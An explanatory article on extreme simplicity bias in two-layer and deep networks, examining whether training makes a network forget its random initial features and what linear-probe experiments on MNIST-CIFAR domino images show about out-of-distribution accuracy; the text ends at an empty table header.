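# Extreme simplicity bias: can training make a network forget its random initial features, and what does that mean for out-of-distribution accuracy?

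## What would it mean for a network to forget its random features?

A neural network uses layers of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the labels of a large set of examples. The weights start as random numbers, but even then some of what the network computes from a picture happens to be useful for telling pictures apart.

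In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) considered training data that can be classified using only an easy pattern. They argued that, over long training, the few quantities that track this pattern grow so much faster than all the others that the network in effect forgets the others, including the random ones. They expect that the longer such training continues, the harder it becomes to adapt the network to data in which the pattern no longer holds.

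The claim matters in practice because engineers routinely reuse a trained network by keeping its inner layers and refitting only the last layer. This works only if the inner layers still contain the features the new task needs. The claim is also ambiguous, because "forget" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### What a feature is and how a probe reads it

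A *feature* is a quantity that a network computes from its input, usually one output of the last hidden layer, the layer just before the answer. The two-layer networks that Tsoy and Konstantinov analyse show the arrangement in its barest form:

f(x) = u₁·max(v₁·x, 0) + … + uₘ·max(vₘ·x, 0)

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers. Each hidden unit j has a list of weights vⱼ. It computes the weighted sum vⱼ·x and replaces it with zero if it is negative, and the result is feature j. The *readout* then uses the weights uⱼ to combine the m features into one score, whose sign gives the class. A deep image classifier has many more earlier layers, but it also ends with a list of features and a linear readout.

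*Random initial features* are the ones a network computes before any training, when every vⱼ is still random. One random unit divides the space of pictures along an arbitrary plane and measures how far a picture lies on one side of it, which tells us almost nothing about whether the picture shows a car. But thousands of these units together locate a picture fairly well, and a suitable weighted sum of them can separate classes that no single plane in pixel space could. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a wide enough random one-layer network makes two sets of inputs linearly separable with high probability. They give two bounds on the necessary width, one that grows exponentially with the dimension of the input and one that does not depend on it.

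The random layer adds no information in doing this. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) explains why using the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that nothing computed from an input can hold more information about the label than the input did. But a simple classifier can extract that information more easily from some layers than from others.

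Alain and Bengio introduced the *linear probe* to measure that. The experimenter freezes the network, collects the features h for a set of labelled pictures, and fits a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to them. This is multi-class logistic regression, in which each class gets a weighted sum of the features and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. The fit is a convex problem with no false minima, so a poor score is unlikely to come from a failed fit. It may well come from information that the features hold in a non-linear form, because the probe measures only linear separability. A probe on very many features can also memorise its own examples, so it should be scored on held-out pictures.

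Probes can extract useful information from untrained networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained convolutional network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports 10.3% accuracy from 4,096 random features, against 3.4% for a linear classifier on about 150,000 raw pixel values. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that a probe could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. Accuracy for shape and texture was above 60% there, against a chance level of 4.3%, but only about 25% in an untrained ResNet-50.

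The usefulness of random features varies a lot with the architecture and the question, and 10.3% is far below what a trained ImageNet classifier achieves. Because random features are a poor substitute for learned ones, losing them would hurt mainly where training doesn't push the network to learn anything better, as when the training data contain a shortcut.

### Networks that use only the easiest cue

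*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. *Extreme simplicity bias* is when a network relies only on those and ignores all other predictive features. The starting point is Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020). *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* uses "feature" to mean a part of the input, such as one coordinate or one half of a picture. "Cue" is a clearer word for this, since "feature" can then refer to the quantities inside the network.

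Earlier work had mostly treated the preference for simple functions as a good thing that partly explains why huge networks generalise at all. Shah and colleagues wanted a setting in which it could do harm, so they needed a definition of "simple". By their definition, a cue is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. They then built data sets from cues of chosen simplicity. In a linear cue, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one piece separates them. In a "5-slab" cue, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the classifier needs four pieces. One of their data sets has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

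To find out which cue a trained network used, they shuffled that cue across the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. They then measured the AUC, which is 1.0 when the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance. The AUC fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear coordinate, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the slab coordinates at once. The same happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in a wide network trained on data with 249 slab coordinates and a single linear one. Networks could learn the slabs when the linear coordinate was absent, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples.

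The picture version, later called *domino images*, stacks an MNIST digit on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits lowered their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. But the photographs were also almost enough to tell the classes apart, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

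The most damaging result is that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. In one variant of the data, the linear coordinate allows only 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab coordinate allows 100%. The networks still used the linear coordinate and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix this.

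Shah and colleagues also proved a result for a small case, in which a network with one hidden layer trains on data with one linear cue, one 3-slab cue and d − 2 coordinates of pure noise. After training, the weights on the linear cue exceed those on the slab cue by a factor of roughly √d. This gap arises because the linear weights grow while the slab weights stay close to their random starting values, so training doesn't erase the initial slab weights.

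Later work has extended and qualified this picture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, objected that "feature" had no rigorous definition and defined the bias without using the term. Under their definition, a network's output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, even though a separate network could classify well from what the projection leaves out. They also found this bias on real images, including a set of water birds and land birds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the choice of cue depends on the amount of data. A cue's complexity adds a fixed penalty, while its errors add a penalty that grows with every example, so enough data can favour a complex cue over a simpler one that makes more errors. By this argument, a simple cue that makes no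 errors, like the digit in the domino images, keeps its advantage at any amount of data.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the two-class domino test with a four-layer network. Swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser, did not help. Yunis then trained a probe on the middle layers, and it distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That figure pools five networks from the early rounds of a procedure that bars each new network from using the main weight directions of its predecessors, and Yunis considers it probably too high, given the size of the probe. It is therefore weak evidence about how much one ordinary network retains. Still, the middle layers can evidently carry some trace of the photograph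 even when the outputs ignore it completely.

### Three things "forget" could mean

Suppose a network has only two last-layer features. Let s be the digit signal, +1 for a zero and −1 for a one, and let p be the photograph signal, +1 for a car and −1 for a truck. The two signals always agree in the training images, but in the shifted images the digits are random and the correct label is p.

Suppose the layer outputs (s, p), and the readout puts a weight of 1 on s and 0 on p. The network is then right on half of the shifted images. But the layer still outputs p at full strength, so a new readout with weights (0, 1) gets every shifted image right. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) use the term *shallow forgetting* for the corresponding failure on old tasks, where the network's outputs become wrong but a linear probe can still recover the right answers.

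Now suppose training stretches s and shrinks p, so that the layer outputs (10s, p/10). This loses no information, but p is now a hundred times smaller than s, and the readout needs a weight of 10 to get the score that a weight of 1 gave before. A fitting procedure that allows large weights will find p, but one that penalises them may recover it only partly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) calls such shrinkage *fading*, and adds that it makes a feature less readable only where the feature's direction in the layer overlaps with the directions of other features. The two features in this example do not overlap, but overlap is common in real layers, which often encode more features than they have units. A large feature can then obscure a small one that it overlaps.

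If p shrinks to zero, the layer outputs (10s, 0). A car and a truck under the same digit then produce identical outputs, so no readout, linear or not, can recover p from this layer. Masip and colleagues say that the feature has *vanished*. A linear probe can also fail when p is still recoverable. If the layer outputs (s, s×p), no linear readout classifies all four combinations of digit and photograph correctly, but multiplying the two numbers gives p exactly. *Deep forgetting*, Lanzillotta and colleagues' term for the loss of linear separability, is therefore a weaker condition than erasure.

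### Two kinds of accuracy on shifted data

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data are data in which some regularity of the training data no longer holds, such as the match between digit and photograph. Two quite different numbers go by the name of OOD accuracy. *Unchanged-classifier accuracy* is the accuracy on OOD data of the trained network exactly as it is. *Refitted-probe accuracy* is what a linear probe achieves on held-out OOD data after the experimenter has fitted it to other labelled OOD data. For the two-feature network, with a readout that uses only s, they come out as follows:

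| Last-layer features | Unchanged classifier | Refitted probe, no limit on weights |
|---|---|---|
| (s, p) | 50% | 100% |
| (10s, p/10) | 50% | 100%, with ten times the weight on p |
| (10s, 0) | 50% | 50% |

The unchanged classifier is at chance in every row, so its accuracy does not distinguish them. That accuracy is still the relevant measure for someone who must use the network in a new situation without labelled examples from it. The refitted probe needs such labels, but it shows what can still be predicted from the features.

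The gap between the two can be large in real networks. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) describes networks trained on two CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence. Training on the second task lowered the network's own accuracy on the first from 85% to 63%, while the accuracy of a refitted probe dropped by only 5.7%. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found a similar gap in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data. Several methods cut accuracy on an unwanted class to 0%, but the networks' features were still far from those of networks trained without that class, and retraining on a few of its examples restored the class faster. Both cases concern features that the networks had learned and once used. Random features are different because an untrained network's readout is also random, so its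 outputs never made good use of them.

The claim of Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore has to be about refitted-probe accuracy, and they tested it by fitting new probes at successive points in the training of a network on ten-class domino images. The forgetting they describe is closest to fading, since they write that their mechanism only makes the simple features grow faster and does not directly remove the others. An output that follows the digit is not evidence of this forgetting, because it would look the same with every random feature intact. Supporting the claim requires showing that a refitted probe gets worse as training continues, and explaining why training should enlarge a few features and leave the rest near their starting size.

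## How could training make a few features outgrow all the others?

The proposed answer is compound growth. In a network that starts from very small weights, each hidden unit grows roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends on how closely its output follows the labels. Two units that start at the same size but grow at different rates can soon differ in size by a large factor. Tsoy and Konstantinov turned this idea into theorems about two-layer networks. Their theorems about early training apply to almost any data set, but their result about forgetting covers only one special family and depends on an assumption they checked by simulation but did not prove.

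### Each neuron grows on its own at first

The network is the two-layer one from before, f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼφ(vⱼ, x), except that φ(v, x) is max(v·x, 0) with its corner very slightly rounded so that it has a derivative everywhere. A *neuron* here means a hidden unit and its output weight. There are n training examples, each with an input xᵢ of length at most 1 and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Training lowers the logistic loss, which is the average of ln(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))). This loss falls as the outputs take the right sign and grow larger. The theory assumes *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

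The starting weights are random numbers multiplied by a small initialisation scale σ. Tsoy and Konstantinov also assume that the weights are balanced, meaning that |uⱼ| equals the length ‖vⱼ‖. Gradient flow preserves this balance because uⱼ² and ‖vⱼ‖² change at the same rate. A single number, the neuron's *size*, therefore gives the magnitude of both, and the sign of uⱼ never changes. The feature φ(vⱼ, x) is proportional to this size, while the neuron's contribution to the output, uⱼφ(vⱼ, x), is proportional to its square.

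Under gradient flow the output weight changes at the rate

duⱼ/dt = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ φ(vⱼ, xᵢ), with pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢf(xᵢ)))

The factor pᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong label for example i. It is near 1 for an example that the network gets badly wrong and near 0 for one that it fits well. It is also the only place where one neuron's growth depends on the others, since f contains all of them. But when the weights are tiny, f is tiny too, and every pᵢ is close to ½. A neuron of size 0.01, for example, adds at most about 0.0001 to any output. Replacing every pᵢ with ½ gives much simpler equations:

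duⱼ/dt = G(vⱼ) and dvⱼ/dt = uⱼ∇G(vⱼ), where G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(v, xᵢ)

The function G measures how well a unit separates the classes. It is large and positive for a unit that responds mainly to positive examples, large and negative for one that responds mainly to negative examples, and near zero for one that responds equally to both. G depends on the data and the unit's own weights, but not on the other units or how many there are.

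Let v̂ⱼ be the unit vector in the direction of vⱼ. Then G(vⱼ) is the neuron's size times G(v̂ⱼ), so the size grows exponentially at the rate sⱼG(v̂ⱼ), where sⱼ is the sign of uⱼ. If uⱼ and G(v̂ⱼ) have the same sign, this rate is |G(v̂ⱼ)|. If they have opposite signs, the neuron shrinks at first. But the neuron also turns as it trains, always towards directions where sⱼG is higher, so its growth rate never falls, and a neuron that starts out shrinking can begin to grow.

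In the two-class domino images, a unit that responds to zeros but not to ones has a large |G|. A random unit usually responds about equally to both classes, so its |G| is close to zero.

### Small differences in rate become large differences in size

Let λ be the largest value of |G| over all directions. Suppose two neurons have settled into their directions, and one grows at the rate λ and the other at λ/2. If both start at 10⁻⁴, then by the time the faster one reaches 10⁻¹, it has grown by a factor of 1,000 and the slower one by the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

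| Starting size of both | Faster neuron ends at | Slower neuron ends at | Slower as a share of faster: size | Slower as a share of faster: contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.0032 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.032 | 32% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the two units would respond equally strongly to the input if they were the same size. In general, if the fastest neurons grow from size σ to r at rate λ, a neuron growing at rate λⱼ ends at (σ/r)^(1 − λⱼ/λ) times their size. Smaller initial weights make the exponential growth last longer and so widen the gap, which is why the theory needs them.

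The slower neuron also grew in both cases, and became smaller only relative to the faster one. For a linear probe, which reads the features directly, the relevant figure is 3%, not 0.1%.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's Theorem 4.1 is a rigorous version of this comparison. It divides the neurons into *prominent* ones, which turn towards a direction where |G| reaches its maximum λ, and the rest, which approach directions with some lower rate λⱼ. Let r be a small target size and set σ = r^(1+κ*), where κ* is a positive constant. At the time T₁ = (1/λ) ln(r/σ), as r goes to zero:

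- a prominent neuron has a size proportional to r, with an error of at most order r^(1+κ*), and its direction is within order r^(κ*) of one that maximises |G|;
- any other neuron has a size of at most order r^(1+κⱼ), where κⱼ = κ*(1 − λⱼ/λ).

Dividing the second size by the first gives r^(κⱼ), the same ratio as in the worked example, which goes to zero as r does. The best directions depend only on the data, so a wider network only places more neurons along the same few directions. It does need enough neurons for at least one to reach each best direction. The number needed to reach a given direction with probability 1 − δ grows only in proportion to ln(1/δ).

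However, the bound is useful only when the weights are extremely small. In the proof, κ* equals 2/(b/λ − 1), where b limits how abruptly a neuron's turning can change as its direction changes. The more closely φ resembles a true ReLU, the larger b can be, and a large b makes κ* very small. If κ* were 0.01, for instance, a neuron with half the top growth rate would have κⱼ = 0.005, and the bound would put it at 3% of the prominent size only when r was around 10⁻³⁰⁰. The bound is probably this weak because the proof uses worst-case estimates, not because real networks separate so slowly. For weights of ordinary size, the worked example and the simulations are better guides than the theorem.

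The number of neurons also matters more than the phrase "independent of width" suggests. Tsoy and Konstantinov hold the width m fixed while σ goes to zero. At a fixed σ, a thousand slow neurons could together match one fast neuron if each contributed 0.1% as much. A very wide network would therefore need a smaller σ for its slow neurons to be negligible as a group.

### The gap survives growth to ordinary sizes

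Theorem 4.1 covers training only while all the weights are still tiny. Theorem 4.4 extends the analysis until the prominent neurons reach a size of order √ε, where ε is a small constant that does not depend on the starting scale. By then the outputs are no longer negligible, and the neurons affect one another through the factors pᵢ.

The theorem also requires that no training example lie too close to the boundary where a prominent neuron switches on. Under this condition, the prominent neurons stay within ε of the directions they had found, and every other neuron has size at most of order r^(κⱼ), which still vanishes as the starting scale goes to zero. The proof shows that the other neurons can't catch up during this period even if they grow at nearly the top rate, but it doesn't show that the gap widens.

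The whole network then behaves like a much smaller one, with a single neuron for each best direction. For example, two neurons of sizes 0.3 and 0.4 that point the same way are equivalent to one of size 0.5, because a neuron's contribution is proportional to the square of its size and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. This construction is called an *embedding* of the small network in the large one. Tsoy and Konstantinov took it from *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and use it to study a network of any width by studying one with only a few neurons.

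### Training to zero loss on an XOR pattern

To study the end of training, Tsoy and Konstantinov used data with an XOR-like pattern, in which no straight line can separate the two classes. Positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the first two coordinates, and negative examples cluster around (0, 1) and (0, −1). The data may have any number of other coordinates, as long as they are small and symmetric.

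In the simplest version, with just one point at the centre of each cluster, G has an easy formula:

G(v) = (|v₁| − |v₂|)/8

where v₁ and v₂ are here the first two coordinates of a single unit's weights. On vectors of length 1, G has its maximum of 1/8 along the first axis and its minimum of −1/8 along the second, so there are four best directions.

Suppose a neuron starts at 30 degrees to the first axis, where G is about 0.046. If its output weight is positive, it starts growing at about 37% of the top rate, turns towards the first axis and speeds up. If its output weight is negative, it shrinks at first, turns past 45 degrees towards the second axis, and then grows. Nearly every neuron therefore ends up along one of the four best directions and counts as prominent. Here the random features lose their importance mainly because the neurons that compute them turn, not because some neurons grow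 too slowly to keep up.

Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that the same four directions remain the best when the clusters are moderately spread out. They also bounded the chance that random neurons reach all four. A given neuron has roughly a one in four chance of going to a particular direction, because it must have the right sign and start in the right half of the space. By this bound, 20 neurons have about a 98.7% chance of reaching all four when the clusters are tight.

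The final stage of training differs from the earlier ones because the logistic loss is positive for any finite output. To bring it to zero, the weights must grow without limit. The theory therefore asks only about the direction of θ, the vector of all the network's weights, and compares directions by their *normalised margin*:

γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖²

Doubling every weight multiplies both the outputs and ‖θ‖² by four, so γ depends only on the direction of the weights. γ is high when even the worst example gets a large correct output relative to ‖θ‖². Lyu and colleagues restate a general theorem that applies once the average loss is below ln 2/n. Every example must then be classified correctly, since a single error would add at least ln 2/n to the average. By the theorem, the loss then goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to one that satisfies the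 first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin.

With one point per cluster and four neurons of equal size a along the four best directions, every correct output is a² and ‖θ‖² is 8a², so the margin is 1/8. Shrinking one neuron lowers the margin because the smallest output falls relative to ‖θ‖². Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that, for clusters that satisfy their assumptions, this equal arrangement is a strict local maximum of the margin, so any small change in the direction of θ lowers it. This also holds in a wide network, where weight in any other direction only adds to ‖θ‖².

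Lemma 5.5, the result about forgetting, shows that for a small enough starting scale σ, the direction θ/‖θ‖ of the full network converges to the equal four-neuron arrangement, spread over however many neurons the network has. The proof first follows the small network until its weights are large and its direction is close to the final one. It then makes σ small enough that the large network passes close to the same point. A theorem of Lyu and colleagues then shows that once a network's weights are large enough and its direction is near a local maximum of the margin, the direction stays near that maximum. The proof establishes that a suitable σ exists but does not estimate how small it must be.

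### The unproved step

Lemma 5.5 assumes that the four-neuron network itself converges to the equal arrangement (Assumption 5.4). In their conference slides, Tsoy and Konstantinov likewise say that the large network behaves like the small one at the end of training if the small one converges.

They proved part of what the assumption requires. If the clusters are very tight and the four neurons start at sizes within a factor of 1,000 of one another, with the largest between 0.001 and 0.5, the small network reaches perfect accuracy, with a correct output above 4.67 on every example. An output of 4.67 corresponds to a loss of about 0.0093, which is below ln 2/n only when the number of examples, n, is at most 74. For larger data sets, this result alone isn't enough to apply the general convergence theorem. Even when it applies, that theorem allows any direction that satisfies the first-order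 conditions, so it wouldn't by itself show that the network reaches this particular one.

For the rest they relied on simulation. They trained a four-neuron network whose neurons started at very unequal sizes, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, and plotted the results for three such arrangements. The sizes eventually became almost identical and the neurons approached the predicted directions. The equations contain a mechanism that evens out the sizes. The cluster with the weakest neuron has the smallest outputs and so the largest factors pᵢ, which make that neuron grow faster than the others.

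They also tested the full prediction in a network with 4,096 randomly initialised neurons and two-dimensional data, using an ordinary ReLU. They set σ to 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, and ran ordinary gradient descent for 8,192 passes through the data. The scale of the first layer grew about eighteenfold, from 0.3 to 5.5. Almost all the neurons ended up along the four predicted directions, and the few that did not had smaller weights. This is good evidence that the alignment doesn't require the vanishingly small weights of the theorem. But with only eighteenfold growth, a neuron growing at half the top rate would still be about a quarter as large as the fastest. The alignment in this test is therefore probably due more to neurons turning than to their growing at different rates.

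In another run they placed the clusters 60 degrees apart instead of 90, which is outside the assumptions of the lemma. The neurons again lined up with the extremes of G, but these were no longer the directions of the clusters. If the positive clusters lie at 0 and 180 degrees and the negative ones at 60 and 240, then G is highest at −30 and 150 degrees, at right angles to the negative clusters. A neuron pointing in one of these directions responds less to the positive examples than one aligned with them would, but it barely responds to the negative ones. The features that grow most are therefore the ones that best separate the classes, which need not be the ones that best match a typical example.

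### Outgrown, not deleted

Tsoy and Konstantinov write that the "network forgets all features except those learned at the beginning of training". If "forgets" means that something disappears, this is stronger than the lemma supports. The lemma concerns θ/‖θ‖, which divides each weight by the norm of the whole weight vector, so a weight's relative size can shrink while the weight itself stays the same. For example, if one weight grows from 5 to 500 while another stays at 0.01, the second one's relative size falls a hundredfold.

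This can happen with the data set that has one point per cluster. Suppose the inputs have further coordinates, all zero in the training examples. With ordinary ReLU units, gradient flow changes vⱼ only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the weights on the further coordinates never change. A unit might end up computing max(2.2x₁ + 0.01x₃, 0), where 0.01 is its random starting weight on x₃. Different units have different random weights on x₃, so the layer still responds to x₃ in new data, but much more weakly than to x₁.

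Approximately the same thing happens in the setting that Lyu and colleagues studied, where a straight line can separate the data and every input appears alongside its negative. Early in training, the equations reduce to repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix. Its largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction of the label-weighted average of the inputs, and every input direction at right angles to this average has an eigenvalue of zero. Each unit's weights therefore grow exponentially along the average and stay about where they started along the other directions. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that the weights on a more complex cue can remain near their random values.

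Nor does the share of the random weights fall quickly once the network fits its data. For the four points, let z be the correct output on each example, which is the square of each neuron's size. When the four neurons are equal and aligned, z obeys the equation

dz/dt = z/(2(1 + e^z))

Starting from neurons of size 0.01, z takes about 120 units of time to reach 5. Doubling the weights from there brings z to 20 and takes another 51 million units. Training also almost stopped in Tsoy and Konstantinov's four-neuron simulations, so they increased the learning rate exponentially to reach the later stages. So although the lemma is about infinite time, at a fixed step size most of the dominance of the simple features comes from the early exponential growth. Other data sets with examples that are harder to fit could keep the gradients large for longer.

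Whether the small neurons ever become useful depends on the error that the prominent ones leave. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly pointed out in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) that with realistic starting weights, some small neurons remain in every region of weight space after the early phase. These can become important later, when the loss falls and the best directions change. Kumar and Haupt proved a similar result in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2024). Near certain saddle points, where training stalls for a while, the small weights either line up with directions determined by the remaining error or stay close to zero.

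A perfect shortcut removes this second chance to grow. Once the network can use the digit in a domino image to classify every training example correctly, all the factors pᵢ become small together. A unit that responds to the photograph then grows almost no further, even though the photograph also predicts the label. If the shortcut fails on some examples, the factors for those examples stay large and can still make other features grow.

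### How the result fits with other theory

The function G and the idea of neurons growing at different rates go back to Maennel and colleagues. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to pass through five points on a line. With large starting weights it learned a complicated curve, but as they reduced the starting scale, the curve approached straight segments between the points. They explained this by showing that, in the limit of small weights and small steps, the neurons move towards a limited set of directions before the loss changes much. The set of possible final functions is then finite and doesn't depend on the network's width. Tsoy and Konstantinov consider this analysis informal and its bounds too weak to separate prominent neurons from the rest.

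Lyu and colleagues had already rigorously analyzed training from start to finish on the symmetric, linearly separable data described above. On this data, G is a linear function with only two extreme directions, which are opposite. The network behaves like one with two neurons, and they proved that this smaller network converges, so they needed no counterpart to Assumption 5.4. If the initial scale is small enough, the full network converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin, with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random start. They also showed that this result is fragile, since adding three suitable points to any linearly separable data set can make training converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the network could have achieved.

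Tsoy and Konstantinov extended the early part of this analysis to data that are not linearly separable. Earlier proofs of simplicity bias, including that of Morwani and colleagues, required data that were linearly separable or one-dimensional. For general data, however, Tsoy and Konstantinov can show only that the features lie at the extremes of G, not what those extremes are.

Boursier and Flammarion also proved early alignment at about the same time, in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), as did Kumar and Haupt for a broader class of networks. According to Tsoy and Konstantinov, neither result measures how much faster some neurons grow than others, which is what matters for forgetting. Boursier and Flammarion do work with the true ReLU and need weaker assumptions about the starting weights, but they also require G to have no saddle points.

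The number of directions that survive depends heavily on the data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, show that with many more examples than input dimensions, the directions that attract neurons gather around a set that depends only on the underlying distribution. They expect this set to be small when a small network could have produced the labels. But when all the inputs are at right angles, the number of such directions grows like 2ⁿ for n examples, and the network may keep a large variety of features. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) shows that this variety arises because each neuron turns towards a label-weighted average of the examples it initially responded to, so its direction still reflects its random start.

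Boursier and Flammarion also proved that simplicity bias can last until the end of training when the data come from a linear rule plus noise and the loss is squared error instead of logistic. With enough examples, the network converges to a nearly linear function and doesn't fit the noise, even if it has more than enough neurons to fit it. This helps in their setting because the true rule is linear. The weights also converge to finite values, so the small features don't keep shrinking relative to the large ones. The limit in Lemma 5.5, where their share goes to zero, depends on a loss that keeps falling as the outputs grow.

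In *neural collapse*, a related phenomenon, the last-layer features of all the examples in a class gather around a single point late in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov think its mechanism is probably different from that of simplicity bias, which appears early and whose features need not correspond to classes. But the two mechanisms may overlap. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies collapse in two-layer networks that start from small balanced weights, and its analysis begins with the same kind of alignment phase. A loss of variety in the features late in training could therefore involve both simplicity bias and neural collapse.

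### What the proof leaves out

The theory describes smooth motion, but real training takes finite steps, usually on small random batches of examples. This is probably the least serious gap. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves alignment for gradient descent with finite steps, in a network that learns a linear function. Alignment happens for the familiar reason that, with small initial weights, the part of a unit's weights along the useful direction grows much faster than the rest. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) trained networks with 4, 16 and 64 neurons on one random example at a time, and all 20 runs at each width aligned before they fitted the data. The starting weights also predicted each neuron's share of the final function, so the sizes of the neurons kept some trace of the random start even after their directions had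 converged.

Weight decay is a more important omission, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the equations above, a random weight that receives no gradient keeps its starting value. With weight decay it would shrink exponentially, so a feature that is only outgrown in the theory could disappear in practice.

The proof also doesn't cover large starting weights. With these, the outputs are not close to zero at first, so the neurons affect one another from the start and the function G no longer describes their growth. In the extreme case, known as the lazy regime, the features hardly change during training.

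The largest gap in the argument is depth, because the exponential growth depends on having two layers. If three layers of equal size a multiply one another, the growth rate of a is proportional to a², so growth accelerates as the weights get larger and early differences matter even more. The alignment results also concern two-layer networks, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its links with deep learning, describes their extension to deeper ReLU networks as widely open. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect forgetting in a deep image classifier but doesn't prove that it happens there, and Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for it using domino images.

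## What did the probe experiment on domino images find?

Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for forgetting in a realistic network by training an image classifier on domino images and fitting new probes to its features at intervals. Late in training, a probe with an L2 penalty lost about eight points of accuracy on shifted images, while a probe without a penalty lost none. One would expect this if some useful features became relatively small without disappearing. But the accuracy rose early in training before it fell, so the features that shrank may have been learned during training rather than present in the random initial network.

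### Training on matched images, probing on unmatched ones

The experiment used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas Shah and colleagues had used two of each. The label is always the class of the photograph. In the training images, each class of photograph is paired with its own digit. Every car appears below a 1, for example, so a network can predict every label correctly from the digit alone. In the shifted images the digits are random, so a network that uses only the digit is right about one time in ten.

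The standard splits of the two data sets gave 50,000 matched images and 10,000 unmatched ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov held back a quarter of each for validation, then trained the network on the remaining 37,500 matched images and fitted the probes on the remaining 7,500 unmatched ones. They scored the probes on the 2,500 unmatched images they had held back.

The network was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, with smaller filters in its first layer to suit small pictures. Tsoy and Konstantinov multiplied all its starting parameters by 1/32 to imitate the small starting weights assumed in their theory. They then trained it for 256 epochs, or passes through the training images, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random batches of 128 images, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate rose to 0.125 over the first 32 epochs and then fell steadily.

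At intervals they passed the unmatched images through the network and collected the last-layer features. Before fitting a probe, they divided all the features by a single number:

X_norm = X / √((1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ²)

Here Xᵢⱼ is feature j of image i, and n is the number of images. This scaling gives the list of features for an image an average squared length of 1, which makes different epochs comparable. But dividing every feature by the same number keeps their relative sizes the same. In the earlier two-feature example, a layer that outputs (10s, p/10) becomes roughly (s, p/100). So if the digit features grow while a photograph feature stays the same, the photograph feature shrinks in the data that the probe receives.

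Tsoy and Konstantinov fitted two multi-class logistic regressions to each set of features, one with a weak L2 penalty (inverse strength C = 1,000) and one with no penalty. To make sure the fits converged, they restarted the fitting procedure 50 times, each time from where it had stopped.

### A drop with the penalty but not without it

The refitted probe's accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%. The network reached about 90% when Tsoy and Konstantinov trained it on plain CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. When the probe's target was the digit instead of the photograph, its accuracy was about 99%. They concluded that the network relies mainly on the digits.

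That conclusion is probably right, but we can't infer much about forgetting from these numbers. The domino network never needed to learn about photographs, as a network trained on plain CIFAR-10 does, so most of the gap between 45% and 90% may come from features it never learned. The 99% is also less striking than it seems, because digits are easy to classify even from random features, as Alain and Bengio found.

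The evidence for forgetting is the change in accuracy over time:

| Starting weights | Matched training pairs | Penalty on probe | Change in accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
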